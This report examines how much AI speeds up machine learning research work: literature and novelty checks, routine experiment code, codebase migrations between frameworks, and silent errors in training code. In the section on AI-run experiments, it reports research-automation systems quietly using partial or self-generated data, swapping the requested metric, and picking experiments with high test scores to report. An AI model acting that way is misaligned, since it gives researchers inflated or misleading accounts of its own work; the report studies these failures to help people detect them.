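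Skipping reference checks has become riskier. In 2026, ACL, one of the conferences in Sakai and colleagues' audit, rejected over 100 papers that it had already accepted, after human experts confirmed that some of the papers' references did not exist. CERN Courier (2026) reports that authors who post unchecked AI output on arXiv risk a year's suspension. Lijo proposes a "breakeven defect cost", the loss per undetected error that would cancel out a tool's benefit. If a search tool saves an hour per paper but lets through one extra fabricated reference in every ten papers, the saving disappears if each such reference wastes ten hours. Resubmitting a paper could easily take longer than that, although most fabricated references still go unnoticed.

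### Establishing that an idea is new

AI can quickly show that an idea is old by finding one real paper that already contains it, but an empty search is much weaker evidence that an idea is new. Suppose a researcher has 200 ideas, half of which have already appeared in exactly one paper each, and the tool finds such a paper 65% of the time. It finds papers for 65 of the 100 old ideas and nothing for the other 35 or the 100 new ones, so 26% of the 135 empty searches are for ideas already published. If the tool finds the paper only 41% of the time, as GPT-5.6-Sol did with papers in questions that set boundaries, the figure rises to 37%. Repeating the search with another tool helps less than one might expect, because different tools often miss the same papers.

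Automated novelty checks have made this kind of mistake. *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (Shahid, Radensky and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI Scientist, a system that automates whole research projects, searches for keywords and compares an idea with the papers it finds. If it reaches no decision within a set number of rounds, it classes the idea as new. Independent evaluators found that it had classed micro-batching, a well-established training technique, as novel.

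In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to look for earlier work that resembled 50 research documents written by language models. The experts judged that 24% of the documents paraphrased existing work or borrowed heavily from it. Automatic plagiarism detectors were poor at catching this copying. The experiment suggests that a motivated expert can find overlaps that software misses.

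Even with the right papers at hand, novelty is partly a matter of judgement. Shahid and colleagues had two experts classify ideas as new or not new using the same papers. Their agreement was 0.68 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In four of their eight disagreements, one expert had overlooked a detail in a paper. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) reports that language models' verdicts on novelty also systematically fail to match the reasons the models give. A researcher therefore still has to read the closest papers and compare them with the idea before relying on a model's verdict.

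## How much time does AI save on routine experiment code?

AI makes routine experiment code much faster to write, but the amount of finished work rises far less. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found that programmers who had adopted AI coding tools wrote 17.3 times as many lines of code but published only 1.3 times as many releases. Those programmers worked on software of all kinds, and research code has an advantage over most of it because a script for one experiment often never has to run again.

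### What this code is and why models write it well

In the learning-rate project, the new schedule takes a dozen lines, but the first run also needs four other pieces of code.

| Piece | What it does | How a typical mistake shows |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration file | Lists the settings of a run, such as the schedule, the peak learning rate and the seed | The program stops because a setting is missing |
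| Data loader | Reads text from disk, cuts it into pieces of equal length and groups them into batches | The first training step crashes on a batch of the wrong shape |
| Logging hook | Records the loss and the learning rate every hundred steps | The chart stays empty |
| Job script | Asks the computing cluster for GPUs and starts the run | The cluster rejects the job |

Public code contains a huge number of data loaders and job scripts that differ mainly in names and numbers, so a model rarely has to invent anything. The request is short too, since "record the learning rate every hundred steps" leaves little to interpret. And most mistakes show within a minute, which lets an agent read the error message, change the code and try again without a person. (Silent errors are the exception, such as a loader that mixes test text into the training data.)

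Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026), in *ML-AutoResearch*, tested how far this loop gets without human help. They had GPT-5 invent small machine learning tasks and write a configuration file, starter code and an evaluation script for each. When a trial run crashed or gave no usable score, their system either sent GPT-5 the error log and asked for a repair or had it rewrite the code from scratch. They included the second option because repeated repairs tended to get stuck on a flawed design.

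Of 914 candidate tasks, 555 (61%) eventually ran from start to finish. Some of the tasks that GPT-5 invented may have been unworkable, so a researcher with a sensible request and a current model should get working code more often. But the trial only required the code to run and return a finite score. GPT-5 later made up to 256 attempts at each of the 555 tasks and never produced a valid solution for 72 of them. Those 72 tasks may have been hard, or their code may still have been broken.

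### How much more do programmers produce?

Cai and colleagues did not time anyone, so randomised trials with general software developers come closer to measuring a speed-up. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites trials in which developers finished isolated tasks 21% to 56% faster with AI. If "faster" here means 21% to 56% less time, AI sped up the work by a factor of 1.3 to 2.3. Isolated tasks are more like writing a new job script than changing code deep inside a large codebase, so these trials are a reasonable guide to routine experiment code, though the tools have improved since.

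A study by He and colleagues measures output rather than time. It followed 802 developers at a business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technical chief set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before someone merges it into the main version. The average developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

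Other things besides AI use changed in those months, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, relative to coworkers whose AI use did not change in the same month. Their main estimate is a 46% increase in output. The quarter of developers who used AI most roughly tripled their output and light users gained nothing, but high productivity may lead to heavy AI use as well as result from it. Two stricter statistical methods put the average gain at only 14% and 18%, and neither result was significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

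The extra pull requests seem to be real work rather than the same changes split into smaller pieces to meet the target, because the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. Routine maintenance, such as tests and documentation, grew no faster than pull requests as a whole, while bug fixes and new features grew faster. This doesn't show that AI helps less with routine code, because every new feature also contains routine code.

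Demirer and colleagues looked at later steps in turning code into finished software. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

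| Output per developer | With AI, relative to without |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 1.3 |

To explain why the gain shrinks, Demirer and colleagues use a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. If both have equal weight, an assumption made only for illustration, one stage looks like this:

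output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 comes from an estimated elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for human effort. If code and effort both start at 1, output is also 1. Doubling the amount of code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%. Even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%, because people still have to review, combine and test what the AI has written.

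*Who is using AI to code?* (2026) found a similar gap in code written in Python, the main language of machine learning. It estimates that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States and that this has raised programmers' output by 3.6%.

Machine learning projects have the same kind of bottleneck, though they rarely end in a release. A new data loader is useful only once someone has run an experiment with it and understood the result.

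### Tools and plots that nobody would have made

Some of the extra code is for work that people would otherwise have skipped. *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) reports an August 2025 survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers, which is the source of the 50% productivity gain mentioned earlier. The most common daily use of Claude was debugging (55% of respondents), followed by understanding existing code (42%) and implementing new features (37%).

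The 27% of Claude-assisted work that would not have happened without AI included interactive dashboards, documentation, tests and exploratory work that would not have been worth doing by hand. Anthropic also classified 200,000 transcripts of coding sessions from February and August 2025. In the August transcripts, 8.6% of tasks were fixes for minor annoyances that people say they would normally put off. Teams working on safety and later stages of training often used Claude to visualise their data.

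Like the "Cadillac tasks" described earlier, this work adds output without saving time. A researcher who spends half an hour getting an agent to build a viewer for training curves has half an hour less for other work, though the viewer may be worth it if it reveals a failing run a day earlier.

If the surveyed staff used Claude for 60% of their working time, and 27% of that went to work they would otherwise have skipped, the new work filled roughly 16% of their week. Someone who still finished all of their previous work in the remaining 84% was doing it about 1.2 times as fast, a much smaller speed-up than a 50% gain in productivity suggests. Respondents also reported producing more in almost every category of task, so the true speed-up on their previous work was probably higher.

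Extra experiments can also create work for people. Building new features made up 54.6% of coding sessions in the team that trains Claude on its initial data, and much of that work was running extra experiments. Each experiment needs GPU time and someone to interpret the results.

Some respondents said they spent much more time on tasks when they used Claude, either because they had to clean up and understand code they had not written or because they persisted with problems they would once have dropped. The survey probably overstates enthusiasm, since participation was voluntary and the answers were not anonymous. It also covers only the models of mid-2025.

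### What reduces the gain

Private libraries are a common obstacle. A research group may have its own launcher for training runs, which wasn't in any model's training data, and unwritten rules about where results go. One Anthropic employee called this the "cold start problem", where explaining to Claude what the engineer already knows about the team's code can take longer than doing the job. Another employee rarely used Claude for anything that would take less than ten minutes. If a ten-minute change takes four minutes to explain and four to check, the speed-up is 1.25, but a five-minute correction raises the total to 13 minutes, which is slower than working without Claude.

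Results from He and colleagues fit this explanation. Developers who started using AI produced 44% more pull requests in code repositories created since 2022, but only 12% more in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from zero. Older code tends to have more unwritten rules, though the newer repositories also used more modern technology.

An agent that can read the group's code and documents can partly overcome this problem. OpenAI reports that its agents are particularly good at troubleshooting internal research infrastructure. Several teams that held office hours to help researchers with failing experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one team has stopped holding them.

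Even with access to a project's files, agents miss decisions that the current request doesn't repeat. *ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 75 requests from researchers' recorded sessions with agents, in machine learning and other sciences. It gives them the project's files as they were when the request was made, including old drafts and failed attempts, and a summary of the earlier requests still in force. It checks their work against about 16 yes-or-no criteria per task. The best model, GPT-6.1-Sol, met every criterion on 66% of tasks.

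Three other models passed about 69% of tasks when the checks covered only the stated request and general good practice. When the checks also covered earlier decisions and the project's files, their scores fell to between 28% and 40%. In one case, an agent adapted a search system but put the indexes for all datasets in one shared folder, although the project needed them kept apart. Part of the drop comes from the scoring method, because a task had to meet every check to pass, so adding checks could only lower the scores. But two of the models tied on the first set of checks and were 12 percentage points apart on the full set, so the extra checks also revealed a difference in ability.

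Agents also write more code than a task needs. Demirer and colleagues found that lines per commit grew about sixfold. Some of the extra lines may be useful tests, but someone has to read them or accept them unread. At the company He and colleagues studied, each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from 39% to 21%. Reassuringly, the share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, but an unnecessary function can stay in a codebase for years.

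Skipping review can make a speed-up look larger than it is. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined reviews in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with such traces. The gap disappeared when every contributor counted equally, so a few prolific contributors probably caused it. In the group with the most automation, the "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

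### Code for a new method

Code that implements a new method is harder to write than a data loader. Public code contains no close copies of it, its description may fill several pages of a paper, and a wrong version can train without any visible problem.

Lin and colleagues describe a request to repair the training code for CylindFormer, a model from a research paper. Two agents got training to resume, with the loss and the parameters changing as they should. One passed all 20 checks, but the other passed only 16 because it had changed how the code handled coordinates and altered the losses that the paper specified. In another attempt, an agent wrote a component called KPConv, which is supposed to combine information from neighbouring points in space, but used standard layers that processed each point separately. The many examples that help a model write routine code may also lead it to write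 a familiar but wrong version of a new method.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a related habit in *MLToolBench*. Agents make a familiar change before looking at the data, for example replacing a simple network with a more elaborate one without first checking whether the inputs are on a common scale. Giving agents tools for such checks did not help by itself. Gemini 3.6 Flash's success rate fell from 65% to 61% when it had the tools, while a smaller model that the researchers had trained to use them reached 69%.

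AI agents also often leave out essential components of an implementation. When *EXP-Bench* (2025) had agents carry out experiments from published AI papers, this happened in about 40% of cases. The agents used older models, so current ones probably leave out less.

It is unclear how much harder new methods are than routine code. In ARE-bench, the seven models passed all the data and environment setup checks in 86% of the tasks that had any, compared with 71% for code. But a task had about seven code checks and only two setup checks, which made it harder to pass all the code checks. If the checks were independent, the models passed about 94% of the individual setup checks and 95% of the code checks, so these scores don't show that setup is easier.

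Checking time differs more clearly. Of GPT-6.1-Sol's 76 failed attempts in ARE-bench, 47 missed only one or two checks. Repairing such a result may take minutes, but the researcher first has to find the fault without a list of 16 checks to work from. In the learning-rate project, it therefore makes sense to skim the job script and read the dozen lines of the schedule closely. Plotting the learning rate after every update and comparing it with the intended curve takes a few minutes and would reveal a schedule that counts batches instead of updates.

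## Can AI migrate and refactor large machine learning codebases?

Migration is a good job for AI because migrated code, unlike code for a new method, can be compared with an earlier version. A migration moves existing code to a new framework, interface or version, while refactoring changes the structure of code without changing its behaviour. Engineers at Google and LinkedIn mostly estimate that AI makes migrations two to eight times faster, but few of them timed the work. In machine learning, the new code must also train like the old code, and confirming this takes much longer than confirming that the code runs.

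### The steps of a migration

Many of Google's systems stored identifiers, such as customer numbers, as 32-bit integers, which cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. As the numbers began to run out, Google started moving to 64 bits. *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes how three developers did this for 39 identifiers. Changing the definition of an identifier takes one line, but code all over the company may depend on it. One function, for example, reads the first bit of an identifier by shifting it 31 places. It now has to shift 63 places, but the code still compiles if the shift is left at 31.

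The table follows their account, except for the repair step, which comes from *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues, 2025). That paper describes the same project and three others.

| Step | What happens | Who or what does it |
|---|---|---|
| Find | An indexing tool follows references to the identifier, up to five links away | Ordinary software, after a developer picks the identifier |
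| Sort | Rules separate the places that need changing from irrelevant ones | Ordinary software; developers settle unclear cases |
| Edit | The model changes each file, in three separate attempts | The model; developers where it fails |
| Build and test | The system compiles the code and runs the existing tests | Ordinary software |
| Repair | The model reads the error message and tries a fix | The model, then developers |
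| Review | A developer inspects each change, and the code's owners approve it | People |
| Release | Teams introduce risky changes slowly and watch for problems | People |

Google splits large migrations into small batches, so that each team reviews only the changes to its own code. Old and new code therefore have to work together during a migration. When Google replaced a date and time library, it sometimes had to put conversion functions between migrated and unmigrated code.

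A similar process works for refactoring. Google's products contain thousands of flags that switch experimental features on or off. Once a flag has had the same value for a long time, one of its two code branches never runs, and the model can delete that branch without changing what the program does. The model does this well in the main code but has trouble with tests that combine several flags, which people also find difficult.

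### How much time Google saved

In twelve months, the three developers submitted 595 changes to identifiers. The model produced 36% of the changes alone and drafted another 38% that the developers corrected. The developers wrote the remaining 26% by hand. The model made 69% of the 93,574 edits, measured in characters.

The developers estimated that the system halved the total time, a speed-up of 2. Ziftci and colleagues did not track hours, and the developers had helped to improve the system they were judging, but the estimate is plausible. The developers made 30.5% of the edits themselves, so if editing had been the whole job and the model's edits had taken no human time, the speed-up would have been about 3.3 (1 ÷ 0.305). According to Nikolov and colleagues, the estimate also includes reviewing and releasing the changes, which would lower the speed-up.

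In another project, Google converted 5,359 test files to a newer version of a Java testing library in three months. Google committed about 87% of the AI-generated code unchanged. Reviewers could not keep up, so Google limited how many changes it generated each week. For the date and time library migration, technical leads estimated an 89% time saving, or a speed-up of about nine times. That estimate covers only small groups of interdependent files, and the larger groups needed careful ordering and coordination with reviewers.

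### Moving models between frameworks

The Google projects above concerned ordinary software. Migrating a machine learning model usually means changing its framework, the library that supplies the building blocks of neural networks and computes the gradients used to train them. Google is moving thousands of models from TensorFlow, an older framework, to JAX, which works better with Google's TPU chips. The code can't be translated line by line because TensorFlow layers store changing values internally, while JAX code has to pass those values in and out explicitly.

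*A Multi-agent AI System for Deep Learning Model Migration* (Nikolov, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) divides model migration among three agents. A planner orders the steps so that parts with no dependencies come first, an orchestrator hands out a few steps at a time, and a coder writes, builds and tests the code. The agents also receive guides based on models that people had already migrated.

The researchers tried the system on six YouTube models and had a separate agent, running on the same AI model, check the results against a list of required features. The new code contained 82% to 95% of the features for small models, but only 59% to 65% for large ones. A single agent without the planner or specialised guides included 59% to 66% of the features for small models and 9% to 22% for large ones. It usually got the architecture right but often left out loss functions and evaluation metrics. These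 scores measure completeness, so code with a perfect score could still contain errors.

People had spent about 16 and 32 hours migrating two production models by hand. With agents, they spent about 2 and 5 hours reviewing and fixing the code until it trained to equal quality, a speed-up in human working time of 8 and 6.4 times. However, the agents' guides came from two models that people had migrated earlier. If these were the same two models, the agents had an unusually close example to follow. For small open-source models, experts estimated a speed-up of only 1.7 times, because there was less work to save and someone still had to read the new code.

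Google's public claims go beyond what these timings show. *Pioneering AI-assisted code migration* (Rogers and Ranganathan, 2026) says that AI can reduce several months of engineering to a few weeks, but the larger of the two timed models took a person less than a week of working hours.

LinkedIn is moving its models from another framework to PyTorch. *Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle* (Ray, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 92 of 115 runs of its system completed code generation and full training, with an engineer reviewing the code before full training. Of those 92 runs, 77 produced a model that met the quality requirements, which is 67% of all runs.

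LinkedIn's teams estimate that a migration now takes two weeks instead of eight. This elapsed time includes waiting for training runs, so the speed-up in engineers' working time could be more or less than fourfold. When a model needed its own manual fixes, they took an engineer about two days.

### Why the new version can train differently

Two versions of a model can pass the same tests and still train differently, sometimes because their default settings differ. Batch normalisation, a common layer, divides each value by √(variance + ε), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Nikolov and colleagues point out that ε defaults to 0.001 in TensorFlow's Keras library and 0.00001 in Flax, a library for JAX. The two outputs differ by only 0.05% when the variance is 1, which is small enough to pass many tests, but the Flax output is 41% larger when the variance is 0.001. A test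 on typical inputs could easily miss this, so Google's system searches for the input that makes the old and new layers differ most, as Rogers and Ranganathan explain.

Other differences appear only in training. Many training runs add a penalty for large parameters to the loss. Keras collects this penalty automatically, but in JAX the programmer has to add it. If an agent forgets, the two versions still give the same outputs for the same parameters, but training leads them to different parameters. The penalty is also easy to get wrong. In the code example that Nikolov and colleagues print to illustrate this difference, the Keras version penalises one layer's weights, while the JAX version penalises every parameter at half the strength.

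*Agentic Framework for Deep Learning workload migration via In-Context Learning* (Liang, Ingram and colleagues, 2026) lists default precision among the differences between PyTorch and JAX. Both normally store numbers in 32 bits, but on TPUs JAX by default rounds them to the shorter bfloat16 format when it multiplies matrices. A bfloat16 number has only two or three significant digits, and rounding differences can grow over thousands of training updates. The same random seed also gives different starting parameters in different frameworks. This is harmless if both frameworks draw the parameters from the same distribution, but their default distributions can also differ.

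Agents translate code much more accurately when they have worked examples and can test their code against the original's outputs. Liang and colleagues had a system translate 11 neural network modules from PyTorch to JAX. With detailed instructions and a chance to fix errors, eight of its modules compiled, but only three had outputs that matched the originals. When the system also had worked examples and recorded outputs from the originals to test against, ten matched. The researchers added both aids at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

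Whole codebases are harder to migrate. *T2J-BENCH* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 63 codebases to move from PyTorch to JAX, with three hours for each. Scores range from 0 to 1 and depend on structure, how closely the numbers match, and how the new code behaves in complete runs. The best standard agent scored 0.68, compared with an average of 0.98 for the researchers' own solutions. It passed 93% of the structural checks but scored only 0.67 for numerical agreement.

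More time alone did not help. When the same agent continued for a second round, 7 of the 63 migrations improved and 22 got worse. When a procedure made it compare its code with the running original, 11 improved and 2 got worse.

### An example of an equivalence check

Suppose the group in the learning-rate project moves its training code to JAX. To check that the new version is equivalent, it first has to decide how much the outputs may differ. Liang and colleagues allowed a difference of 0.0000001, which is sensible for small outputs. But neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers between 8 and 16 are about 0.000001 apart, so outputs of that size would have to be identical to pass. LinkedIn's checks are looser, with an absolute tolerance of 0.001 and a relative tolerance of 1% to 5%.

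The group compares three things, starting with the cheapest. For the outputs, it copies the old version's parameters into the new one, gives both the same batch of text, and turns off anything random. For the gradients, which are the lists of slopes that training uses to update the parameters, it keeps the same set-up and calculates

relative difference = ‖new gradient − old gradient‖ ÷ ‖old gradient‖

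where ‖ ‖ is the length of the list as a vector (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). For the loss curves, it trains each version from scratch with three seeds and compares the average loss on unseen text. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Comparison | Tolerance | First result | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Largest difference of 0.001 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| Gradients | Relative difference of 1% | 6% (fails) | 0.2% |
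| Average loss after 1,000 updates | Difference of 0.03 | 0.11 (fails) | 0.02 |
| Average loss after 10,000 updates | Difference of 0.02 | 0.05 (fails) | 0.01 |

The gradient comparison fails because the new version lacks the penalty for large parameters, a term that does not affect the outputs. The group adds the penalty and starts the training runs, but the loss curves still differ because the new version draws its starting parameters from a different default distribution. The first two comparisons could not have revealed this because they used parameters copied from the old version.

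Each tolerance for the loss is the largest gap between the old version's three runs. Feng and colleagues also base their tolerance for the final loss on how much the original varies from run to run. Three runs give only a rough estimate of that variation, so a small real difference could go unnoticed.

The loss curves require nine training runs here: three for the old version, three for the new one, and three after the repair. LinkedIn avoids some wasted runs by first training each new model for 30 updates on one GPU. This short run can catch a loss that doesn't fall, but it would miss a slightly wrong penalty.

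### Where migration gains most and least

AI saves the most time when the old program still runs and people can easily compare its behaviour with the new program's. A project can then succeed even without existing tests. Mistral's *Modernizing complex legacy code with AI agents* describes how the French AI company moved 40,000 lines of an oil-reservoir simulator from Fortran 77 to C++. The simulator had no test suite and no central documentation, so Mistral built a tool to check whether the two versions produced matching numbers.

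Building such a comparison can take much of the time that AI saves on writing code. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) reports that Claude wrote a first version of the core code in about a week, but that checking whether it behaved like the old Python version was harder. Customers of a live service often rely on quirks that no test covers. Anthropic used the old system to check the new one, and teams of Claude agents found and fixed the differences. Google found that setting up numerical tests across two frameworks for its production models could be as difficult as the migration itself, so the researchers used checklists as their main measure.

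AI helps least when the old behaviour cannot serve as a test, or when nobody clearly owns the code. Some of LinkedIn's old models use decision trees, which have no layer-by-layer equivalent in a neural network, so engineers can only check whether the replacement predicts as well. At Google, tests that were already failing blocked the model's correct changes until developers persuaded the code's owners to fix the tests. The 595 identifier changes needed 306 reviewers from 149 teams. If code has no clear owner, someone must first find a person who can say whether its odd behaviour is a bug or something another team depends on.

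## Can AI find the errors in machine learning code, including its own?

AI is good at finding errors that stop a program, but much less reliable at finding errors that let the program run and produce a wrong number. These silent errors are especially dangerous in new research code, which has no older version to compare with.

### Errors that stop the program

Suppose a training run in the learning-rate project ends after two minutes with a message that the GPU has run out of memory. An agent can read the message, find the batch size in the configuration file, halve it and start again. The message narrows the search, and the rerun shows whether the program now works. But a smaller batch can change how the model learns, so the fix can introduce an error into the experiment that the rerun doesn't reveal.

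Researchers at OpenAI now take fewer technical problems to their colleagues. In September 2026, OpenAI published a chart showing that new posts per day had fallen in one of its main internal support channels. As far as the company knows, the questions have not moved to another channel run by people. The team mentioned earlier that stopped holding office hours now works on other improvements to its systems.

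This is good evidence that researchers ask people for help less often, but it doesn't show how much time they save. A researcher might spend an hour with an agent on a problem that a colleague would have solved in ten minutes. Better documentation or more reliable systems could also explain part of the decline. Silent errors also wouldn't appear in the channel, because people ask for help only when they know something is wrong.

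OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a more direct test, which uses 41 real bugs from the company's research experiments that had taken experienced researchers hours to days to fix. GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05%, or 32 of the 41. In the card for an earlier model, GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it expects debugging to be one of the first research skills to improve, because much of it is searching through large amounts of information. The company had also dropped an older test of research questions after finding that some could not be solved under the test conditions.

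A model that scores 78% could save much less than 78% of debugging time. If the 32 solved bugs had each taken a researcher 4 hours and the other nine 24 hours, the model would save at most 37% of the work. All 41 experiments also contained a known bug, so the score doesn't measure how often the model would report a bug in correct code. Six auditing tasks in OpenAI's evaluation come closer to testing unprompted discovery, because the model has to rediscover misbehaving models or faulty training environments without a hint about what to look for.

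GPT-6 Astra scored below the level that OpenAI associates with "High" capability for AI self-improvement. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has since met the High threshold overall, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), so current models may well be better at debugging.

### Five silent errors

A crash is an obvious failure in any program, but a silent bug can produce a wrong number that looks correct. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) argues that there is no universal test for silent bugs, because the right result depends on what a function is for and what data it receives. Someone therefore has to design a test for each case.

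One common mistake concerns the shape of a tensor, which is an array of numbers. Suppose a program stores three predictions as a column and three correct answers as a flat list, and then runs this line:

`loss = ((prediction - target) ** 2).mean()`

The line should compare each prediction with its own target, but because the shapes differ, PyTorch compares every prediction with every target. If the predictions and the targets are both 1, 2 and 3, the loss should be 0, but averaging the nine comparisons gives 1.33. Predicting 2 every time gives a lower loss of 0.67. The loss therefore falls during training as the model learns to give the same answer for every input.

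Language models learn by predicting the next word, and a mask hides the later words from them. If the mask is missing or one position off, the model can copy the answer and look much better than it is.

A program can also average the loss over the wrong items. Suppose one batch has 900 words with an average loss of 2, and another has 100 words with an average loss of 4. The average over all words is (900 × 2 + 100 × 4)/1,000 = 2.2, but code that averages the two batch averages gives 3. Training on that average gives each word in the short batch nine times as much weight as each word in the long one.

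Mismatched evaluation settings cause errors even when the training code is correct. Suppose a baseline and a new model each solve 70% of a set of maths problems, but a fifth of each model's correct solutions are longer than 1,000 words. If a researcher applies a 1,000-word limit to the baseline but not to the new model, the baseline will score 56% and the new model 70%. Faulty speed tests of GPU code are a related problem.

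Test questions that leak into the training text can make a useless method look like an improvement. Suppose an agent rebuilds the training text for the new learning-rate schedule and leaves out the step that removes test questions. Now 200 of the 1,000 test questions are in the training text, and the model has memorised most of their answers.

| Test questions | Old schedule, clean training text | New schedule, leaked training text |
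|---|---|---|
| 800 that did not leak | 496 correct (62%) | 480 correct (60%) |
| 200 that leaked | 124 correct (62%) | 190 correct (95%) |
| All 1,000 (the reported score) | 620 correct (62%) | 670 correct (67%) |

The new schedule appears to gain 5 points. On the 800 clean questions it is 2 points behind, a gap small enough to be chance. In general,

inflation of the score = share of questions that leaked × (accuracy on leaked questions − accuracy on clean questions)

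which here is 0.2 × (95 − 60) = 7 points. Nothing crashes, and the loss curve looks normal.

### Silent errors in AI-run experiments

There is little direct evidence on how often AI-written research code contains errors of this kind. The coding agents tested earlier in this report produced many nearly right results, but the tests counted all unmet requirements, not only silent errors.

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) looked for specific flaws in two systems that carry out whole research projects, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a task that no model could have seen in training, which was to predict whether a hidden rule accepts a sequence of coloured shapes. To detect leaks, they flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels. With 20% flipped, even a model that knew the rule perfectly would score only 80%, so a higher score would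 suggest that the system had looked at the test labels.

Neither system trained on the test data, but both sometimes generated their own data or used only part of the data supplied, without mentioning it in the paper. Even a correctly computed score from such an experiment can come from a different test than readers assume. The systems also chose metrics arbitrarily. Their choices were affected by the order in which the instructions listed the metrics, and they sometimes replaced the metric the user had asked for.

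Both systems also favoured experiments with high test scores when choosing which to report, even when the training or validation results were weak. This inflates the reported scores even if no test questions leak into the training data. Suppose a system tests ten variants on 1,000 questions each, and every variant would get 60% right in the long run. Chance moves each score by about 1.5 points, so if these chance errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 62.4% on average.

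Both systems date from 2025, so the results show which errors to look for rather than how often current agents make them.

### Do models notice silent errors?

Models miss many mismatches between a paper and its code, such as when the paper describes one learning-rate schedule and the code uses another. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) collected 92 real mismatches from GitHub bug reports and reproducibility papers, added 543 artificial ones, and tested 22 models. The best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, found 43 of the 92 real mismatches (46.7%). Newer models may do better.

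The models had particular trouble when the paper omitted a detail, the input was long, or the paper was not in their training data. New research is never in the training data, so a researcher who checks an unpublished project may get worse results than the average.

Access to the whole project helps AI find errors. Luo and colleagues had a language model judge whether AI-run projects contained any of the flaws they were studying. It was right 51% of the time when it had only the finished paper, which is close to guessing if half the projects are flawed, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. The logs show decisions that the paper leaves out, such as which experiments the system discarded.

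Even a model with 74% accuracy can raise mostly false alarms when flaws are rare. Suppose 10 of 100 projects have a certain flaw, and the model correctly judges 74% of the flawed projects and 74% of the sound ones. It will flag about 7 flawed projects and 23 sound ones, so less than a quarter of the flagged projects will have the flaw.

The results look better when people have already noticed a symptom. *Ekka* (2026) introduces an automated system that searches for the causes of silent errors in vLLM and SGLang, two popular open-source programs for serving language models. The paper collects 90 silent errors from public bug reports, using keyword search and manual checking. It uses 70 closed reports to study how such errors arise and how people diagnose them, and the open ones to test the system. The system diagnosed 17 issues at an average cost of about $30 each. It also diagnosed four new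 errors, all of which the programs' developers confirmed.

Such a diagnosis costs $30 a case, which is less than an hour of a specialist's time in many places, so it is worth trying even if it often fails. But most of this work starts with a report that an output is wrong, and nobody would file one in the leak example, because the only symptom is a better score than expected.

### Checks that catch silent errors

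An agent can deal with a silent error more easily once a test makes it visible. *torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) introduces 18 such tests for PyTorch models. The tests are ordinary software rather than AI, but an agent can run them after every change. One test replaces the first example in a batch with a copy of the second and checks whether the outputs for the other examples change. They shouldn't, because a model normally handles each example separately.

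To measure how well the tests work, Gwardys planted 17 kinds of silent bugs in working models, including ignored masks, mixed-up examples, and an optimizer (the code that updates the parameters) that left out the last layer. A tool got credit only if it raised an alarm on the broken model and not on the original. Gwardys developed the tests on 103 models, then ran the tests unchanged on 191 models of types not used before, with these results.

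| Check | Planted bugs caught | Original models that caused an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One training step runs and gives a finite loss | 0% | 0% |
| Overfitting one batch | 22% | 0% |
| torchtest, a similar library from 2019 | 40% | 24% |
| Monitoring 100 training steps for common problems | 48% | 13% |
| torchtest2 | 78% | 6% |

Overfitting one batch means training on the same few examples until the model memorises them. If the loss won't fall, something is broken. The check is popular because it is simple, but a model that doesn't apply its mask or mixes up examples can still memorise a batch.

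Some alarms on the original models revealed real bugs. In the first group of 103, an earlier version of the tests raised serious alarms on four. One was wrong and two described intended behaviour, but the fourth revealed a bug in GCViT, an image model in the widely used timm library. The code was meant to give each image's summary to all the parts of that image, but it assigned the summaries in rotation, so parts of one image received the summary of another. This made the model's output for an image depend on which other images were in the batch. Replacing `repeat` with `repeat_interleave` fixed the bug.

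A typical torchtest2 run takes one second, but its results on planted bugs overstate how well it would do on real ones. Of 28 PyTorch bugs that other researchers had reproduced from the programming forum Stack Overflow, only three were silent errors that such tests could detect. Tests of this kind could also detect only three of 18 real training errors published with another tool, TrainCheck. TrainCheck detected 18 of the 20 errors in its own study, most of them in distributed training and the software underneath it. However, it needs recordings of correct runs to learn what normal training looks like, and a researcher with a new method may not have them.

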